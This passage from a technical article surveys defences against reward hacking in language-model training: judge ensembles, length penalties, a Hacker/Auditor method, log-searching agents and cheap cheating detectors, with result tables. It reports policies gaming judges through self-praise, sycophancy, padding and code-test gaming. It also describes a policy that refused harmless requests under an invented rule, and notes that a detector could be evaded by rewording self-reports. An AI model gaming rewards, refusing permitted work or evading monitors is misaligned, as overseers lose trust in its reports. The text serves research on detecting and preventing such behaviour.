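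The best pair included GPT-4o-mini, which also graded this benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The evaluation used half of the test's 198 questions, so that difference is less than one question. There is decent evidence that disagreement is worth using, but only weak evidence that the resulting policies are much better.

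An ensemble also can't correct errors that its members share. Two judges that both reward self-praise will agree on it with high confidence. In the chatbot environment, Liu, Sun and Zheng found that an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the base policy.

A more cautious variant subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, the policy maximizes $\hat{r} - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how uncertain the reward estimate is. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer with a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 2 gets 6, while one with a score of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 6.5. The penalty discourages unfamiliar answers, including good ones, and does little to deter exploits that the reward model scores highly with little uncertainty.

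### Simple checks and changing rubrics

A program can check some things, such as length, more reliably than a judge can. Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The share of answers at the 4,000-character limit fell from 42.9% to 0.2%, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of the gain in score may have come only from the test no longer cutting off the ends of answers. Still, the penalty is one of the easiest remedies to apply, and it did no visible harm.

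When the answer is code, a program can run it to check whether it works. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method that rewards a model's reasoning only if the resulting code works. Persuasive reasoning then gets no reward on its own, although the policy can still exploit weak tests.

A simple check might have stopped the deceptive Llama policy, which refused harmless requests, invented a rule against them, and then praised its own refusal. Adding rules to the judge's prompt didn't help, but a separate program that flags refusals of ordinary requests probably would have. Someone would first have to read the outputs to know what to check for.

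Revising the rubric during training addresses a different problem, missing criteria. The medical rubrics, for example, rewarded complete answers but included little about errors. After a few hundred steps, a developer could have noticed that the answers were getting longer and less accurate, and added criteria for length and accuracy. The same survey lists a method for search agents that updates a reusable collection of rubrics as the policy changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues also mention changing rubrics and explicit prohibitions as ways to reduce reward hacking, but point out that neither detects it.

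Each time a language model revises the rubric, its idea of a good answer replaces a little more of the user's. These revisions also make scores from different stages of training hard to compare. Keeping some old answers and scoring them again with each new rubric would help.

### Training an attacker first

Beigi and colleagues search for a reward model's flaws before the main training run. They train a policy called the Hacker to get high scores from a frozen reward model, and a small network called the Auditor to detect the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while scoring an answer. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor classifies its answer as genuine, so each has to adapt to the other during training.

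The main run multiplies each reward by $A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. In one test, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a typical genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps 4%.

They compared this method with several others on the same three problems. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

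| Training method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Code problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
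| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty reduced exploitation here but lowered helpfulness by 9 points. A KL penalty acts on all answers, while 26% to 42% of answers were exploits at the end of ordinary training. The Auditor can suppress the exploits without affecting most other answers, which is probably why it had the best results. Even with the Auditor, gaming was almost five times as common as before training.

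Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model works less well because it's a one-time fix that the policy can get around. But they also freeze the Auditor during the main run, expecting it to keep working because it has already faced the Hacker, an opponent that tried to evade it. That is plausible for runs like these, though a longer run or a more capable policy might discover exploits that the Hacker never tried.

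The Auditor's reported error rates are 4–7% for genuine answers and 5–9% for exploits. In a different test, however, it rated a genuine answer above an exploit only 82% of the time. That figure would be higher if the error rates had been measured on the same answers, so they must come from an easier set.

The method also requires the reward model's activations, which developers can get from an open model but not from a judge they can use only through a company's interface. They can still audit such a judge by calculating the exposure of known kinds of worthless answer.

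Another option is a second judge that looks only for cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives such a judge a description of how the evaluation works and a list of ways to manipulate it, and the judge rates each answer from 0 to 10. Judges use different parts of that scale, so a threshold copied from another project could flag nearly everything or nothing. The researchers therefore set the threshold separately for each judge and environment.

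### Finding hacking in the training logs

An exploit that looks harmless in one answer may be obvious across a whole training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the step where reward hacking began. The agent can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean scores or the bias the researchers added. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when it started to spread.

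They tested it on the six CHERRL runs with reward hacking:

| Run | Hacking began at step | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 82 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | 5 |
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 75 | 7 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 6 |

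The average error is 20 steps. Most of it comes from the layout run, where hacking spread so slowly that its start could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443 under reasonable definitions. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately, with an average error of 46 steps when it used its Opus model. Two simpler monitors that looked at each training step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

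These are good results for a detector that isn't told what to look for. But each run had only one added bias, and because all six contained hacking, they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent compares early answers with late ones, so it's better suited to choosing which saved version to go back to than to stopping a run in time, and it would presumably miss bad behavior that was present from the start.

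Having a large language model read every episode is expensive. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a network with only 14 million parameters to detect cheating in records of agents working at the command line. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 83% of the cheating, compared with 71% for a language model judge. They estimate that the network costs about a ten-thousandth as much per record as the judge.

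The detector depends heavily on what the agents write about their own reasoning. It caught only 9% of the cheating without that text, and a version trained without it caught 23%. This is a serious weakness if the detector is part of the training reward, because a policy could learn to describe its cheating differently instead of stopping. The cheating agents in the data were also told to cheat, so they may have been more open about it than a policy that learned to cheat during training.

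The detector also raises false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 episodes involved cheating, it would flag 83 of those and about 495 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Having a person review only the flagged episodes could still save a lot of reading, but automatically punishing every flagged episode would mostly punish honest work.

### Using a few human labels well

People can label only a small share of what a policy produces, but those labels can correct an estimate based on many AI labels. Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 negotiations. A person then labels a random 200 of them and approves 60%, while the judge approved 80% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 20 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate for all 10,000 is about 60%. If the person and the judge disagreed on 48 of the 200, the margin of error is around 6 points.

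This corrects an average, which is enough to track drift or choose a stopping point. But training requires identifying which negotiations the judge got wrong, so the correction has to depend on the kind of behavior, for example by subtracting more from giveaways than from balanced trades. Liu, Shi and Sun cite work by Xia and colleagues (2026), who combine many biased AI labels with a limited number of good human ones and prove that this recovers people's preferences under certain conditions. Just mixing the two kinds of labels may bring no improvement, as Google's experiment with summaries showed.

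The choice of examples to label also matters. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one answer wins. A comparison with $p = 0.5$ is therefore about five times as informative as a similar one with $p = 0.95$. Liu, Shi and Sun describe several methods that select uncertain comparisons for this reason.

Labeling only the uncertain cases can miss reward hacking, because a successful exploit is an answer that the reward model scores wrongly but with high confidence. It would be better to divide the labels among uncertain cases, a random sample, and the current policy's highest-scoring answers, where exploits are most likely to appear. Only the random sample should go into the estimate of the average.

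Repeating this during training would also show whether the user's own criteria had changed. The new hire could label 30 negotiations every hundred steps, including a few they labeled in earlier rounds. If they now reject a negotiation they once approved, the prompt needs revising even if the judge has followed it perfectly. This still won't help with behavior that people can't evaluate, and some exploits will fool people as well as the judge.

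### Choosing and combining remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Drift it addresses | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or LoRA | A suitable strength | Large changes from the starting policy | Exploits close to the policy's usual behavior |
| Early stopping | A better measure than the judge | Late declines in the true reward | Flaws that the measure shares |
| Worst-case training | The proxy's correlation with the true reward | Rare behavior that becomes common | Behavior the base policy never showed |
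| Several judges | Judges with different weaknesses | Errors of one judge | Errors the judges share |
| Rule-based checks | A known flaw that a program can detect | That flaw | All other flaws |
| Revised rubrics | Someone who notices what is missing | Gaps in the criteria | Criteria the judge misapplies |
| Auditor | The reward model's activations | Exploits like those the Hacker found | New kinds of exploit |
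| Search of training logs | Answers and scores from the whole run | Habits that spread during training | Habits present from the start |
| Human labels | The user's time | Differences a user can recognize | Rare or well-hidden errors |

A sensible minimum for most projects would be a length check, an audit of the judge before training, and regular human labeling of high-scoring answers. None of these requires access to a model's internals. Using several judges, preferably from different companies, is also worthwhile if the budget allows.

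Fixing one flaw can lead to another, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of worthless answer. Exploits can also carry over between tasks. Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on code gaming, and its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. The defense carried over less well from code gaming to sycophancy. An Auditor trained on code gaming reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, while one trained on sycophancy itself reduced it to 38.4%.

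A developer who blocks an exploit should therefore audit the judge and the current policy again before training continues. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an audit used about one-twentieth as many sampled answers as a training run.
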